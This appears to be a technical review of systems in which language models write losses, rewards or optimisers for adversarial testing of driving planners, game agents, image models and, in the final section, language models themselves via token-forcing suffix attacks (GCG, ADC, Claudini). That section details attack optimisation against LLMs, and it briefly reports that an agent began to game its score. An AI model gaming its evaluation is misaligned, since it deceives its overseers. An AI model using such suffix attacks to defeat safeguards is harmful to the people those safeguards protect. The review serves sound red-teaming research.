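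The researchers gave GPT-4 six helper functions, two worked examples and a description of the array that holds the paths. The helpers convert between coordinate systems, pick out one vehicle or project a path onto a lane. The researchers found that these functions prevented small mistakes in routine operations. One example keeps a vehicle's acceleration below a limit, and the other keeps one vehicle to the left of another. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to write a new loss function for a request such as "vehicle 1 should collide with vehicle 2".

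Zhong and colleagues describe two failures. Asked to make one car cut in ahead of another, GPT-4 wrote a function that drives the first car forwards but never sideways, so it overtakes without changing lanes. The second request was for two vehicles to move to the rightmost lane and then turn right at the next intersection. The function pulls them towards the lane on their right but leaves out the turn. GPT-4 had no map and no helper that could locate an intersection, so better tools might have prevented this failure. The first failure is more clearly a misunderstanding of the term "cut in".

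Some of the code that the paper prints as successful also looks wrong. The loss function for a collision applies a penalty of 1 − d when the distance d between vehicles is under one metre and no penalty beyond that, although the comment above it describes a penalty for being too far apart. Lowering this loss separates vehicles that are within a metre of each other and has no effect on any others, and the pairs in the experiment started 10 to 30 metres apart. Reversing the sign would bring vehicles together, but still only if they were already within a metre. Another function, for a collision from behind, multiplies a yes/no test for contact by a penalty for being in front. The product is zero whenever the cars do not touch, so a drive without a collision already has the lowest possible loss.

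Even so, Zhong and colleagues report that CTG++ produced the requested collision in all 50 test scenes. The printed function can hardly explain this result, and the program that ran may have differed from the one in the paper. Their comparison with other systems doesn't explain it either, because every system that used a loss received the same generated one, so the comparison ranks the traffic models. An older diffusion model that treats each vehicle separately produced the collision as reliably as CTG++, but a larger share of its vehicles crashed or left the road (35.6% against 26.4%). The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 wrote a usable function.

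CTG++ could not detect or repair faulty code. Its researchers proposed running the simulation with a generated loss function, showing GPT-4 the result and asking it to correct the function.

### Template, reasoning steps and debugger

The language model has much less to write in *LD-Scene*. The system prompt gives GPT-4o a Python class to complete, with an explanation of the input array and the goal of encouraging a collision between the adversary and the tested car. It also describes two helper classes, one that penalises overlap between vehicles, treating each as a set of circles, and one that penalises driving outside the road.

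The template that follows is partly finished. It has sections that use the two helpers to keep the other vehicles from hitting each other and to keep every vehicle on the road. The attack section contains only a marker for unfinished code and the user's request. The finished sections serve as examples of how to handle the paths, so the prompt doesn't need the pairs of requests and answers that CTG++ relied on. GPT-4o has to write only the attack term and the weights.

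It does so in three steps. For a request to "overtake the tested car and collide at high speed", they are:

1. GPT-4o chooses a level of aggression. Words such as "aggressive", "forceful" or "high-speed" mean strong, and "gentle", "cautious" or "slight" mean weak. Anything unclear is medium. This request is strong.
2. It gives every term in the loss a weight. The permitted range is 0 to 1 for weak, 1 to 10 for medium and 10 to 100 for strong, so all the weights here must lie between 10 and 100.
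3. It completes the class. For this kind of request, GPT-4o added a term that favours high speed to one that reduces the distance between the two cars.

A plain request for a collision produced only the distance term, and a request for a sharp turn produced a term for turning. The finished class combines this attack term with the two ready-made realism penalties. One penalty affects only the surrounding traffic, while the attack term and the other penalty affect only the adversary, so the loss does not push the surrounding vehicles to join the attack.

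Before using the class, the program runs a unit test, which is a small test with known inputs. If the test crashes, the program sends GPT-4o the code and the error message and asks it to find and fix the fault. The program repeats the test until the code runs or the number of attempts reaches a maximum.

This catches a misspelt function name or an operation on arrays of mismatched sizes. It does less than the remedy Zhong and colleagues had in mind, because GPT-4o receives the error message but not the traffic that its loss produces. The faulty collision function from CTG++ would pass because it runs without an error. Errors of this kind need the checks described in a later section.

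### What the weights change

Suppose that the adversary is one metre from the tested car and that the attack term is the reversed penalty with a threshold of four metres. Its size is 0.75. The adversary is also somewhat close to a bystander, for which it incurs a realism penalty of 0.2. One attack weight from each of the three ranges gives these results:

| Weight on the attack term | Weighted attack term | Its share if the realism weight stays at 1 | Its share if both terms get this weight |
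|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weak) | 0.375 | 65% | 79% |
| 5 (medium) | 3.75 | 95% | 79% |
| 50 (strong) | 37.5 | 99.5% | 79% |

The shares compare sizes and ignore the minus sign on the attack term. With the realism weight fixed at 1, a strong setting leaves the bystander with almost no effect on the loss. But the prompt in *LD-Scene* puts all the weights in the same range. If GPT-4o picks similar values for both terms, their balance stays the same at every level, while the total grows a hundredfold from weak to strong. A stronger setting then makes the loss pull harder against the diffusion model's tendency toward normal driving. CTG++ caps the shift at each step, which would reduce this difference.

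A term's share of the total loss is only a rough guide to its influence, because the search follows slopes. The attack term changes by 0.25 per metre, multiplied by its weight. If the realism penalty uses the same formula and threshold with a weight of 1, it also changes by 0.25 per metre. At an attack weight of 0.5, the attack term's slope is therefore half that of the realism penalty, even though the attack term makes up 65% of the total. At a weight of 5, its slope is five times that of the realism penalty.

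The researchers tested each level with one request. They requested a low-speed collision for the weak level, a realistic, physically feasible collision for the medium level, and an adversary that overtakes first and then collides at high speed for the strong level. The adversary hit the tested car in 30.63% of weak scenarios, 40.75% of medium ones and 39.33% of strong ones. Sideways acceleration rose with each level, from 0.69 to 0.83 to 0.92. The adversary also left the road more often at each level, from 10.81% at the weak level to 14.53% at the strong one.

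The driving did become rougher, but the strong setting caused no more collisions than the medium one. The researchers suggest that a fast overtaking manoeuvre is easy to mistime in slow traffic, which is plausible. But the three requests differ in the manoeuvre as well as the level, so nobody can tell how much of any difference comes from the weights. Giving the same request with three sets of weights would have isolated their effect.

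### Results on recorded city traffic

The main experiment used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. In each scene, the adversary was the vehicle that started closest to the tested car, provided that an attack was feasible. The comparison included two methods with hand-written objectives, AdvSim and Strive. AdvSim is the simulator-based method of Wang and colleagues described earlier, which the researchers rebuilt for this experiment. Strive, from the 2021 paper on accident-prone scenarios, searches for attacks within a learned model of traffic. The last row of the table shows the diffusion model from *LD-Scene* with all guidance switched off.

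| Method | Adversary hits tested car | Adversary hits another vehicle | Adversary leaves the road | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 24.72% | 0.56% | 15.60% | 338 s |
| Strive | 22.69% | 0.90% | 18.94% | 610 s |
| LD-Scene | 40.75% | 4.93% | 12.52% | 229 s |
| No guidance | 1.26% | 6.12% | 11.44% | not reported |

Guidance raised the rate of collisions with the tested car from almost zero to about two in five. *LD-Scene* was therefore much better at finding collisions than the two older methods. A later section discusses how this rate relates to safety on real roads.

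The adversary also hit bystanders at least five times as often as in AdvSim or Strive. The researchers call these rates reasonable, but that is too favorable, because a scenario in which the adversary hits a third car on its way provides little information about the tested planner. The problem comes from the diffusion model rather than the generated loss, since the rate was slightly higher without guidance. Crashes among the bystanders themselves also fell with guidance, from 2.86% to 0.66%, but the older methods had rates of about 0.1% or less.

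The adversary's average acceleration was 1.36, compared with about 0.9 for the other two methods. The researchers count this as a sign of a stronger attack. It could equally be a sign of less realistic driving, because the paper doesn't measure how closely the adversary's acceleration matches that of human drivers.

### How much of the gain belongs to the language model

*LD-Scene* partly answers this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The collision rate was 39.68% with only GPT-4o's attack term, 39.18% after adding a term for the adversary's realism, and 40.75% in the full system, which also has a term for the surrounding traffic. So nearly all of the effect on collisions comes from the term that the language model wrote.

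But any sensible attack term might have done the same. An expert could write one line of code for a loss that reduces the distance between two cars, and the ablation never tests such a loss in place of GPT-4o's on the same diffusion model. Earlier diffusion-based generators, including Safe-Sim and DiffScene, already used hand-written collision losses. *LD-Scene* discusses both but doesn't compare its results with either. AdvSim and Strive differ from it in the traffic model, the search procedure and the loss, so we can't tell which of these differences explains its lead over them.

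The smaller differences in the ablation deserve little weight, because the paper gives single figures without any range. For example, collisions with bystanders rose slightly, from 4.70% to 5.30%, when the term meant to keep the adversary away from them was added, but this may be chance.

The evidence for the debugger is weaker. The researchers do not report how often GPT-4o's first version failed, how many repairs it needed or what happens without the debugger. They also tested few requests. The main results are identical to those for the medium request, so they probably come from that single sentence. High-speed overtaking and sharp turns appear in two illustrated scenarios each. These examples show that GPT-4o can write suitable terms for such requests, but not how often it does.

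*LD-Scene* runs faster than AdvSim and Strive because it needs 20 denoising steps, whereas they must repeatedly run a stand-in for the planner while they search. The researchers credit the diffusion framework for the shorter run time. Asking a language model for code adds time, but only a little per scene if one function serves many scenes.

The language model's contribution is convenience, because a tester can request a new manoeuvre in a sentence without knowing how the array of paths is laid out. To measure that benefit, an experiment would have to give the same requests to GPT-4o and to an engineer, then compare how long each took and how often the resulting traffic matched the request. The collision rate on a single familiar goal does not measure it.

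### Attack goals in words without generated code

In *DarkLLM*, a system for attacking image models, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) let users state attack goals in ordinary language but wrote every loss function themselves. A user might ask it to stop a segmentation model from outlining any objects in a photograph, or to make an image-description model report a pair of stuffed bears that aren't there. DarkLLM then generates a faint pattern of noise to add to the picture.

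Its language model has only about one billion parameters and writes no loss code. It replies with a fixed sentence containing one of four special markers, one for each type of attack. The model's internal state at the marker is a list of numbers that reflects the user's instruction, and a generator turns this list into the noise pattern.

Sun and colleagues wrote all of the loss functions, which were used earlier, during training. For attacks on segmentation, the loss measures how far the model's output is from an empty outline. For attacks that make a model misread an image in any way, the loss is the similarity between the internal representations of the altered and original images. For attacks that aim for a specific misreading, it is one minus the similarity between the altered image and an image of the desired content. Fixed weights balance the losses.

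The expertise needed to choose those losses came from the researchers, not the language model. For segmentation, they first considered common losses such as mean squared error, which compares outputs number by number. The resulting attacks worked on one version of the segmentation model but transferred poorly to others. A loss based on cross-entropy, which pushes each pixel across the border between object and background, transferred better.

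Once trained, the system handles a new instruction in a single pass through the network, without searching or computing a loss. A version with a two-billion-parameter controller got the chosen description from GPT-4o in 67.7% of tests and from Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 60.6%. AnyAttack, an older method that also avoids optimising for each image, reached 60% and 46% in its strongest version. A method that does optimise for each image was slower but reached 86% and 69%.

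DarkLLM can freely vary the content of a chosen description because it learned from many captions. But producing an unfamiliar kind of failure, such as moving a pedestrian's outline half a metre to the left, would require a new marker, a new generator, a new loss and more training. A system that writes loss code can attempt such a request immediately, though it may get it wrong.

### Driving systems after LD-Scene

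Several driving projects from 2026 also give the language model a job other than writing the loss. In *AnchorDrive*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved away from the approach of CTG++ and *LD-Scene* because they consider a loss function a poor match for a sentence, and complex interactions between vehicles hard to encode reliably as a quantity to minimise. One example is the cut-in that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023. The adversary draws level, moves across and then brakes, so a single score for the whole path has to reward each stage at the right moment.

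Their language model instead drives both the adversary and the tested car in a simulation, choosing their accelerations at each moment, while a second language model checks whether each plan advances the goal and obeys the rules. The first model then picks a few key points from the resulting paths, such as where the adversary enters the lane. A diffusion model generates new traffic, guided by a loss that draws the vehicles through those points. The form of this loss is fixed, and the language model supplies only the coordinates. A wrong coordinate is easier to spot than a wrong line of code because it can be plotted on a map. But because the language model also steers the tested car in the first stage, the key points reflect its prediction of how that car would react, not the behaviour of the car's own planner.

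Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) narrow the output further. Their model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained for the task, uses a top-down view of the scene to fill in three fields that describe how the adversary should change speed, how it should turn and which stage of the collision it has reached. The diffusion model takes these fields as input and plans two seconds of driving. After one second, the language model updates the fields from a new view, so the attack can follow the tested car's reactions. The hand-written loss then only has to draw the adversary closer and choose the best of 20 candidates.

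Zhang and colleagues also check whether the collision is the one the user asked for, which *LD-Scene* showed only through illustrations. Each request names the front, rear or side of the tested car, and a collision anywhere else counts as a failure. In 208 scenes based on Waymo's recorded traffic, the adversary hit the tested car in 50.33% of single attempts and hit the requested part in 40.05%. About a fifth of the collisions were therefore in the wrong place, and a plain collision rate would have counted them as successes.

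The loss cannot prevent such errors, because it depends only on the distance between the centres of the two cars and is the same for all three requests. Only the language model's fields specify where to hit. The figures are not comparable with those of *LD-Scene*, because the simulator and traffic data differ and Zhang and colleagues tested only scenes in which an older search method had failed to produce a valid collision. They also did not include *LD-Scene* among their baselines, so structured fields and generated loss code have not yet been compared directly.

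## How does a language model write reward code for training an adversarial agent?

A generated loss can steer one path through one recorded scene. When the target system reacts at every step, as a game player does, a tester may prefer to train an attacker that reacts too. The attacker follows a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what an agent observes into its next action. An adversarial policy controls one agent in an environment shared with the target system and learns behaviour that makes the target fail. It cannot directly alter the target's inputs or parameters, so it can affect the target only through its agent's actions, such as moves in a wrestling game or driving on a road.

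In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues credit Gleave and colleagues with introducing adversarial policies in 2019. Because the target system keeps the same policy while the attacker trains, it acts as part of the attacker's environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. Reward code for such an algorithm need not be differentiable, so a human or language model writing it can use counters, thresholds and yes/no tests.

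### Why a win or a loss teaches slowly

Sumo-Human is a simulated game in which two humanoid robots try to push each other out of a ring. At every step, the attacker receives 395 numbers describing both bodies and the arena, and sets the torque on 17 joints. It wins if the other robot falls or leaves the ring before time runs out.

The simplest reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Like the yes/no test for the stop sign, it gives the search no direction at first, because an untrained attacker mostly falls over by itself and every lost match gets the same score. Even after a lucky win, the attacker gets one number for the whole match, which doesn't show which torques helped. Subtracting the target's reward from the attacker's does not fix this. Peng and colleagues point out that, in attacks on teams of agents, nearly all the early feedback is then negative and training has trouble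 converging.

The usual remedy is a dense reward, which also gives credit for partial progress, such as staying upright. Someone has to decide what counts as progress and how much to reward each kind.

### Eureka and the revision of rewards

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward code for ordinary robot tasks with no adversary. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that list its variables, and wrote a reward function in Python. The goal was to find the reward code R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that reinforcement learning produces from R, and F is a fitness function that measures how well this policy does the task. F came with each benchmark task, and GPT-4 could not change it.

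In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 candidates independently. Some crash, but even if half of all candidates did, all 16 would fail in only about one round in 65,000. The program trains a policy with each candidate that runs and keeps the candidate with the highest F. It then sends GPT-4 that candidate's code and a "reward reflection", which lists the values of F and each reward term at intervals during training. If a term's value never changed, the robot learned nothing from it, and the term may need rescaling. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of the code, and the search ends after five rounds.

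Ma and colleagues tested this on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, and report that the generated rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of them. That figure is the share of tasks on which the generated rewards did at least as well as the experts', which were all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 in the other. Feedback on the separate terms mattered a good deal, since the average score on the nine tasks fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 saw only F. Writing 32 candidates at once also worked less well than writing 16 and revising the best.

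Eureka can improve a reward but, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) objects, it cannot decide what good performance is, because people supply F. This matters little for an attack on a game player, since the game's rules determine who wins, but it matters more in driving, where a collision may be the attacker's own fault. The compute required is a limitation in both settings. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), which proposes a method for robots that needs less compute, notes that thousands of training updates follow each call to the language model.

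### The search in ARCS

In July 2025, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same kind of loop to adversarial policies. Their system, ARCS, uses GPT-4o both as a generator, which writes reward functions, and as an evaluator, which chooses between them. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes four candidate reward functions. Its prompt explains the game, the meaning of each block of the 395 numbers and the conditions for winning.
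2. Each candidate trains its own attacker against the fixed target system in a short run. The sumo prompt speaks of 800 epochs of training, with the win rate and the value of every reward term recorded at intervals of 100.
3. The evaluator receives all four functions with their records and returns the best one.
4. The program puts this function and its record into the generator's next prompt, with advice on revising it. The generator should restructure the reward if the win rate stays near zero, rescale or remove terms that hardly vary, and stop any term from dominating.

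The researchers then use the surviving reward to train the final attacker. They say that the process converges within four rounds and takes 32 calls to GPT-4o. However, they also set the number of rounds to four and don't report success rates for each round, so readers can't tell whether one round would have been enough or a fifth would have helped. The calls probably cost little compared with the 16 training runs.

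A search in Eureka could train up to 80 candidates, and a program chose among them by comparing their values of F. ARCS has GPT-4o choose instead, although the win rates are already recorded and one line of code could find the highest. A language model may help by noticing that a candidate was still improving when its run ended, but it may also choose badly. The ARCS paper does not compare GPT-4o's choices with simply picking the highest win rate.

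### The sumo reward, term by term

The reward that GPT-4o wrote for sumo has these parts:

| Part | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| Standing score | a high torso (weight 0.6) and an upright one (0.4), less a penalty for moving fast |
| Combat score | being close to the opponent (0.6), an advantage in the ring (0.2), and two signs of the opponent's instability (0.1 each) |
| Game rewards | half of the attacker's own reward from the game, less a tenth of the opponent's |
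| Result | a bonus for winning, a penalty for losing |
| Energy | a penalty that grows with the square of each torque |
| Time | a small penalty at every step |

The standing and combat scores together make up a potential Φ, a number for how good the attacker's situation is:

Φ = (1 − w) × standing + w × combat, with w = 0.3 + 0.7 × win rate

At each step, the attacker receives a reward of γΦ(after) − Φ(before), where Φ measures how good its situation is and γ is a discount factor just below one. It therefore earns reward for improving its situation but not for staying in a good one.

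The weight w shifts the reward's emphasis from standing to combat as the attacker wins more often. Suppose that in a ring of radius 3 the attacker closes the distance to its opponent from 1.5 to 1.2, and its torso sinks by 0.1. Ignoring the discount, the combat score rises by 0.06 and the standing score falls by 0.06. For an attacker that has never won, w is 0.3, so the move lowers its reward by 0.024. At a win rate of 60%, w is 0.72, and the same move raises the reward by 0.026. The attacker therefore learns to keep its balance at first and to risk it for a better attack as its win rate rises.

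### Success rates of the generated reward

Jiang and colleagues compared this kind of reward with two older ones in three games and three driving tasks. One older reward depends only on winning or losing, and the other, stronger one uses the same formula for every target system to raise the attacker's reward and lower the target's. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, one robot tries to get past another, and in Kick-and-Defend, one robot shoots at a goal that the other guards. In the driving tasks, the attacker obstructs a car that is merging or leaving the highway, or cuts in front of it. The table gives attack success rates.

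| Environment | Win/loss reward | Fixed formula | GPT-4o's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo-Human | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Kick-and-Defend | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Highway merge | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Highway exit | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Highway cut-in | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The generated reward performed best in every test, beating the fixed formula by six to nine points in the games and by ten to eighteen in the driving tests. The result is consistent, but it is hard to tell how reliable any single gap is. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from one seed to the next. It also omits the number of matches used to calculate each rate. Two equally good attackers would differ by nine points or more about one time in five with 100 matches per method, but almost never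 with 1,000.

The paper also does not state that all three methods had the same amount of training. The reward search used 16 extra runs, and choosing the best of 16 candidates is itself an advantage. It would have been fairer to run the fixed formula 16 times with different weights and keep the best result.

### Critical states

ARCS has another stage, which does not use GPT-4o. This stage identifies critical states, the moments when a bad action by the target system does the most damage. At every step, an auxiliary policy decides whether the target acts normally or takes a random action. The researchers train this policy to lower the target's total reward as far as possible while interfering in only 20 to 40 states. In sumo, the target failed in 65% of matches without interference, 68% with random actions at arbitrary moments, and 88% with random actions at the moments the policy chose.

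The attacker then trains further with an added reward, weighted at 0.3, that applies only in critical states. The researchers intend this reward to favour small changes in what the target observes that cause large changes in what it does. One network predicts the target's next observation, and another imitates the target's choice of action. But the printed formulas compare the networks' outputs with what the target then observed and did. If the networks were perfectly accurate, both differences would be zero whatever the attacker did, so the reward seems to depend partly on the networks' errors.

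With this stage added, the full system reached success rates of 0.65, 0.85 and 0.91 in the three games (in the order of the table), and 0.60, 0.55 and 0.54 on the highway. These figures are not evidence about generated rewards, because the same stage also raised the fixed formula's success rates by four to eight percentage points. In the games, the fixed formula rose to 0.59, 0.79 and 0.86, within one point of GPT-4o's reward without this stage. On the highway, GPT-4o's reward kept a clear lead.

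The search for critical states also requires more access than the paper's threat model allows, because the auxiliary policy replaces the target's actions and the attacker in that model cannot modify them. Developers can easily replace these actions when testing their own system, but an outsider would need a copy of the system.

### Do the rewards fit the target's weaknesses?

The researchers attribute the gains to each reward exploiting the weaknesses of its particular target. ARCS could learn about these weaknesses in two ways. The training records come from matches against that target, so a reward that happens to suit it should survive the selection. The sumo prompt also allows the reward function to query the target's policy, and includes a suggestion to compare the target's actions in normal and slightly altered situations to find where it is unstable.

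GPT-4o did not follow that suggestion in any of the three game rewards that the paper prints. The sumo reward never calls the target's policy and has no constant that obviously describes one opponent. It rewards height, balance, closeness and economy of effort, which would help a wrestler against anyone. The reward for You-Shall-Not-Pass is just as general, rewarding the blocker for staying on its feet, keeping ahead of the runner and lining up with it. If some odd movement on the ground made this particular runner stumble, the blocker would lose reward for standing when it tried that movement.

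The parts of the sumo code that concern the opponent look faulty. One of the two instability terms rewards the attacker when the opponent is more upright than the attacker, which is backwards. The other rewards the attacker when the opponent's torso is below a height of 1, but by then the opponent has fallen and the match is over. Even this reward is tiny, because the code uses the same observation of the opponent for "before" and "after", so the two values nearly cancel. The ring advantage should compare the two robots' distances from the edge. If the opponent's observation has the same layout as the attacker's, the code instead compares two measurements of the attacker's own distance, taken a moment apart. In that case, closeness to the opponent is the only one of the four combat terms that works as described.

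The attacker can still learn to exploit a weakness under such a reward, because the win bonus and the game's own rewards favour whatever beats this opponent. In that case, reinforcement learning finds the weakness, and the generated terms mainly keep the attacker upright long enough for that to happen. This would explain the success rates at least as well as a tailored reward does, unless the code that ran differed from the printed code.

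Swapping rewards between targets would show whether ARCS tailors each reward to its target. A tester could have ARCS write a reward for each of two target systems that play the same game, then train an attacker on each of the four pairings of reward and target. If the rewards are tailored, each should work better against its own target than against the other. If they only encourage good wrestling in general, swapping them should change little. The paper reports no such experiment, and gives one figure per method and game.

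It also lacks a dense reward tuned by an expert. Both baselines are simple formulas, so the results show that GPT-4o's reward is better than rewards that took very little design. Eureka's comparison with the benchmarks' own hand-written rewards was more demanding.

### Generated and expert rewards for adversarial cars

*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, March 2025), a driving study, does include an expert's reward. It used GPT-4o to write rewards for two or three adversarial cars that surround a tested car, and it counted an accident only if the tested car was responsible. The study covered three kinds of accident: during a left lane change, during a right lane change, and from behind. For each kind, GPT-4o described what should happen and when the tested car would be at fault, then wrote six reward functions. The researchers trained a set of attackers with each function, and a person watched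 videos of the results and chose the best function.

The chosen reward for left lane changes first checks that the tested car was moving left. It limits how sharply the adversarial cars may steer and accelerate, and then determines which car caused the collision. These criteria concern traffic and responsibility and would apply to any tested car.

The researchers ran 36 comparisons with VDARS, an earlier method with a hand-written reward, across two road layouts, three driving policies, two numbers of attackers and the three kinds of accident. They trained each attacker with three seeds for 10 million steps. The generated rewards alone had the higher rate in 27 comparisons and the lower rate in eight, with one tie. Their rate was higher in 17 of the 18 highway comparisons. On the roundabout, it was higher in ten and lower in seven, and most rates were low for both methods.

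Some of the highway results overstate the gap between VDARS and the generated rewards. In tests of one planner against two adversarial cars, VDARS produced left-lane-change accidents in 34% of runs, and the generated reward did so in 97%. But VDARS uses a single reward for all accidents, and it produced the other two kinds in another 42% of runs. If the categories do not overlap, its total is about 76%, which is the better figure to compare with 97%. The main advantage of the generated rewards is that a tester can ask for a particular kind of accident and usually get it.

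Generated rewards can also fail. With three adversarial cars and a tested policy that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning, the generated reward for left lane changes achieved a rate of 32%, against 58% for VDARS. Qiu and colleagues then added a second, learned reward. They collected the attackers' drives for all three kinds of accident and trained a model to give a higher total to drives with the wanted accident than to the rest. If a wanted drive totals 2 and an unwanted one 0, the model assigns a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, to the correct preference, and training pushes this towards 100%. Adding the learned reward raised the rate from 32% to 89%. The complete system still had a lower rate than VDARS in four of the 36 comparisons, all on the roundabout, although Qiu and colleagues write that it consistently achieves the highest rates.

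### Rewards without a language model

In October 2025, Peng and colleagues designed a reward by hand that suggests how much a tester can gain without generated code. Their attackers are bystanders, such as neutral soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II, who take no direct part in the target's task. The researchers list the ways the target can fail, which they call failure paths. For a car, these include colliding, arriving late and breaking traffic rules. A person sets a weight for each path, and the reward is the weighted sum. The method doesn't require access to the target's own reward.

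Calculating that sum at every step requires a view of the whole environment, which a bystander may not have. The researchers therefore trained a network to estimate the reward from what the attackers can see. Nobody tells the network what any single step is worth. It has to choose values that add up to the final outcome of the episode:

loss = (outcome − sum of the estimated step rewards)²

If the target usually fails in episodes where a bystander blocks a narrow passage, the network can learn to assign reward to the blocking. This turns a single result at the end of an episode into a dense reward without anyone having to write its terms.

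On a map with eight soldiers a side and two attackers, training took 2 million episodes with this estimator and 18 million with the traditional reward. On average, the estimator reduced the target's win rate there by 80%, and the traditional reward by 20%. On the hardest map, both reduced it by 90%. ARCS used other games and measured success differently, so we can't tell from these results which method is better. Still, they show that a method can beat a simple reward without using a language model.

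Two papers from 2026 each address part of this problem. *PCASim* (2026) has a language model generate adversarial traffic scenarios and uses reinforcement learning to control both the attacking car and the tested one, but it does not describe the language model as writing the reward. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (October 2026) runs a Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, on robots that have no adversary. The search has only two rounds of two candidates. The agent builds the training environment and the evaluator as well as the reward, and picks the winner itself. This removes the need for Eureka's human-written fitness function, but also removes the independent check that function provided. ARCS and AED both obtained their adversarial results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

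## Can a coding agent write the attack algorithm as well?

In the systems described so far, a language model supplied the goal or the score, and people supplied the optimiser, usually a standard one such as guided diffusion or reinforcement learning. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the score and had a coding agent write the optimiser. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and use the output to decide what to do next.

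The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code as the agent. A later revision added agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on two models from Chinese companies, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. All of these agents wrote search programs, which then produced the attacks with white-box access to the target system.

### The token-forcing loss

The target system is a language model, which reads and writes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack is a suffix, a short run of tokens added to the input. Its goal is to make the model's reply begin with a chosen sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_T. The token-forcing loss of a suffix x is

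L(x) = − Σ log p(tᵢ | input with x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. Suppose the target is "the ship landed", with one token per word, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. If a better suffix raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43, and the probability of the whole phrase rises from 36% to 65%. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of loss for prompt injections in 2024.

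The loss is easy to write down but hard to minimise. The gradient estimates how the loss responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a token, but an attack can only replace one whole token with another. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a suffix of 15 tokens has more than 10⁷⁷ possible forms.

Researchers have two main ways around this. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from 2023, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each position, tries several hundred single swaps and keeps the best one. ADC, from 2024, starts with a weighted blend of all tokens at each position, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss while gradually forcing each blend towards a single token.

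These designs use computing time very differently. Panfilov and colleagues gave every method the same budget of arithmetic operations, counting two per parameter and token for running the model forwards and four for calculating the gradient. With seven billion parameters and 25 tokens of text, one run with its gradient takes about 10¹² operations. The budget in the main experiment was 10¹⁷, which allows GCG only a few hundred steps because it tries 512 swaps at each step by default. ADC tries no swaps, so it can run for several thousand steps, even with several searches in parallel. Part of the agent's job was to decide how to use the budget.

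The agent could not change the loss used for scoring, but its optimiser could use a different one internally. In one version, Claude added a term for the target model's internal activations. In another, it took the gradient from the difference of scores that Carlini and Wagner recommended for images in 2016, and used the ordinary loss only to choose between candidates. Neither version led to the best results. Claude therefore wrote some objectives itself, but only to aid the search, and their usefulness was still measured by the fixed loss.

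### The loop

The agent began with a library of more than 30 published attack methods, all rewritten to minimise the token-forcing loss, and a record of how well each had done. It then repeated these steps:

1. Read the existing methods, their results and its own notes.
2. Propose a new optimiser or a change to an earlier one.
3. Write it as a Python class.
4. Submit a job that runs it on a fixed set of training targets within the fixed budget.
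5. Inspect the average loss, and record the idea and what to try next.

This search resembles those in Eureka and ARCS, but those systems had to train a policy to evaluate a reward, and the reward itself could be wrong. Here the score directly measures the stated task, and every small improvement shows up in it. Panfilov and colleagues argue that white-box attacks suit automated research because they provide this dense numerical feedback and because there are strong published methods to start from.

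The loop ran by itself, but people could step in when the agent got stuck or began to game the score. They also changed the model under attack when progress levelled off. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions, the most expensive at $200, and each run used five A100 graphics processors. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, or about 32 hours for 100 experiments.

### Forcing random tokens

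The main experiment used targets of ten random tokens. These targets have no meaning that an optimiser could exploit, so the researchers expected the results to reflect only the quality of the search. In the first version, Claude ran 100 experiments, first on Qwen2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and then on Gemma-7B, with five training targets for each. All three are small open models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers then tested Claude's methods on new targets and on two more models.

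For comparison, they used Optuna, a program that automatically searches for good settings (hyperparameters), such as step size, but can't change a method's code. It ran 100 trials on each of 25 published methods, all on Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares training losses on that model, where lower is better. For methods that Claude went on to tune, it gives the loss after tuning.

| Method | Best training loss |
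|---|---|
| Best of 25 published methods, tuned by Optuna | 1.41 |
| Claude's first attempt: GCG with parts of several other methods | 5.24 |
| A simpler version of the same | 4.15 |
| ADC with rescaled gradients | 0.54 |
| The same with a different way of adding up the loss | 0.12 |
| ADC with random changes whenever a search gets stuck | 0.37 |

Claude overtook the best of Optuna's 2,500 trials with its sixth method, the first to combine ADC with rescaled gradients. The rescaling comes from I-GCG, which reduces the gradient at certain points inside the target model to give a more direct path through the network more influence.

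Test losses matter more than training losses, because a search can fit its settings to five particular targets. In the revised paper's table, Opus 4.6's best method has a test loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the tuned baseline. The paper's formula sums the loss over tokens, but its code listings average it, and the reported values make sense only as averages. A loss of 0.26 then corresponds to a typical probability of 77% for each target token, compared with 9% for the baseline. The probability of getting all ten tokens in a row is about 7%, compared with one in 44 billion for the baseline.

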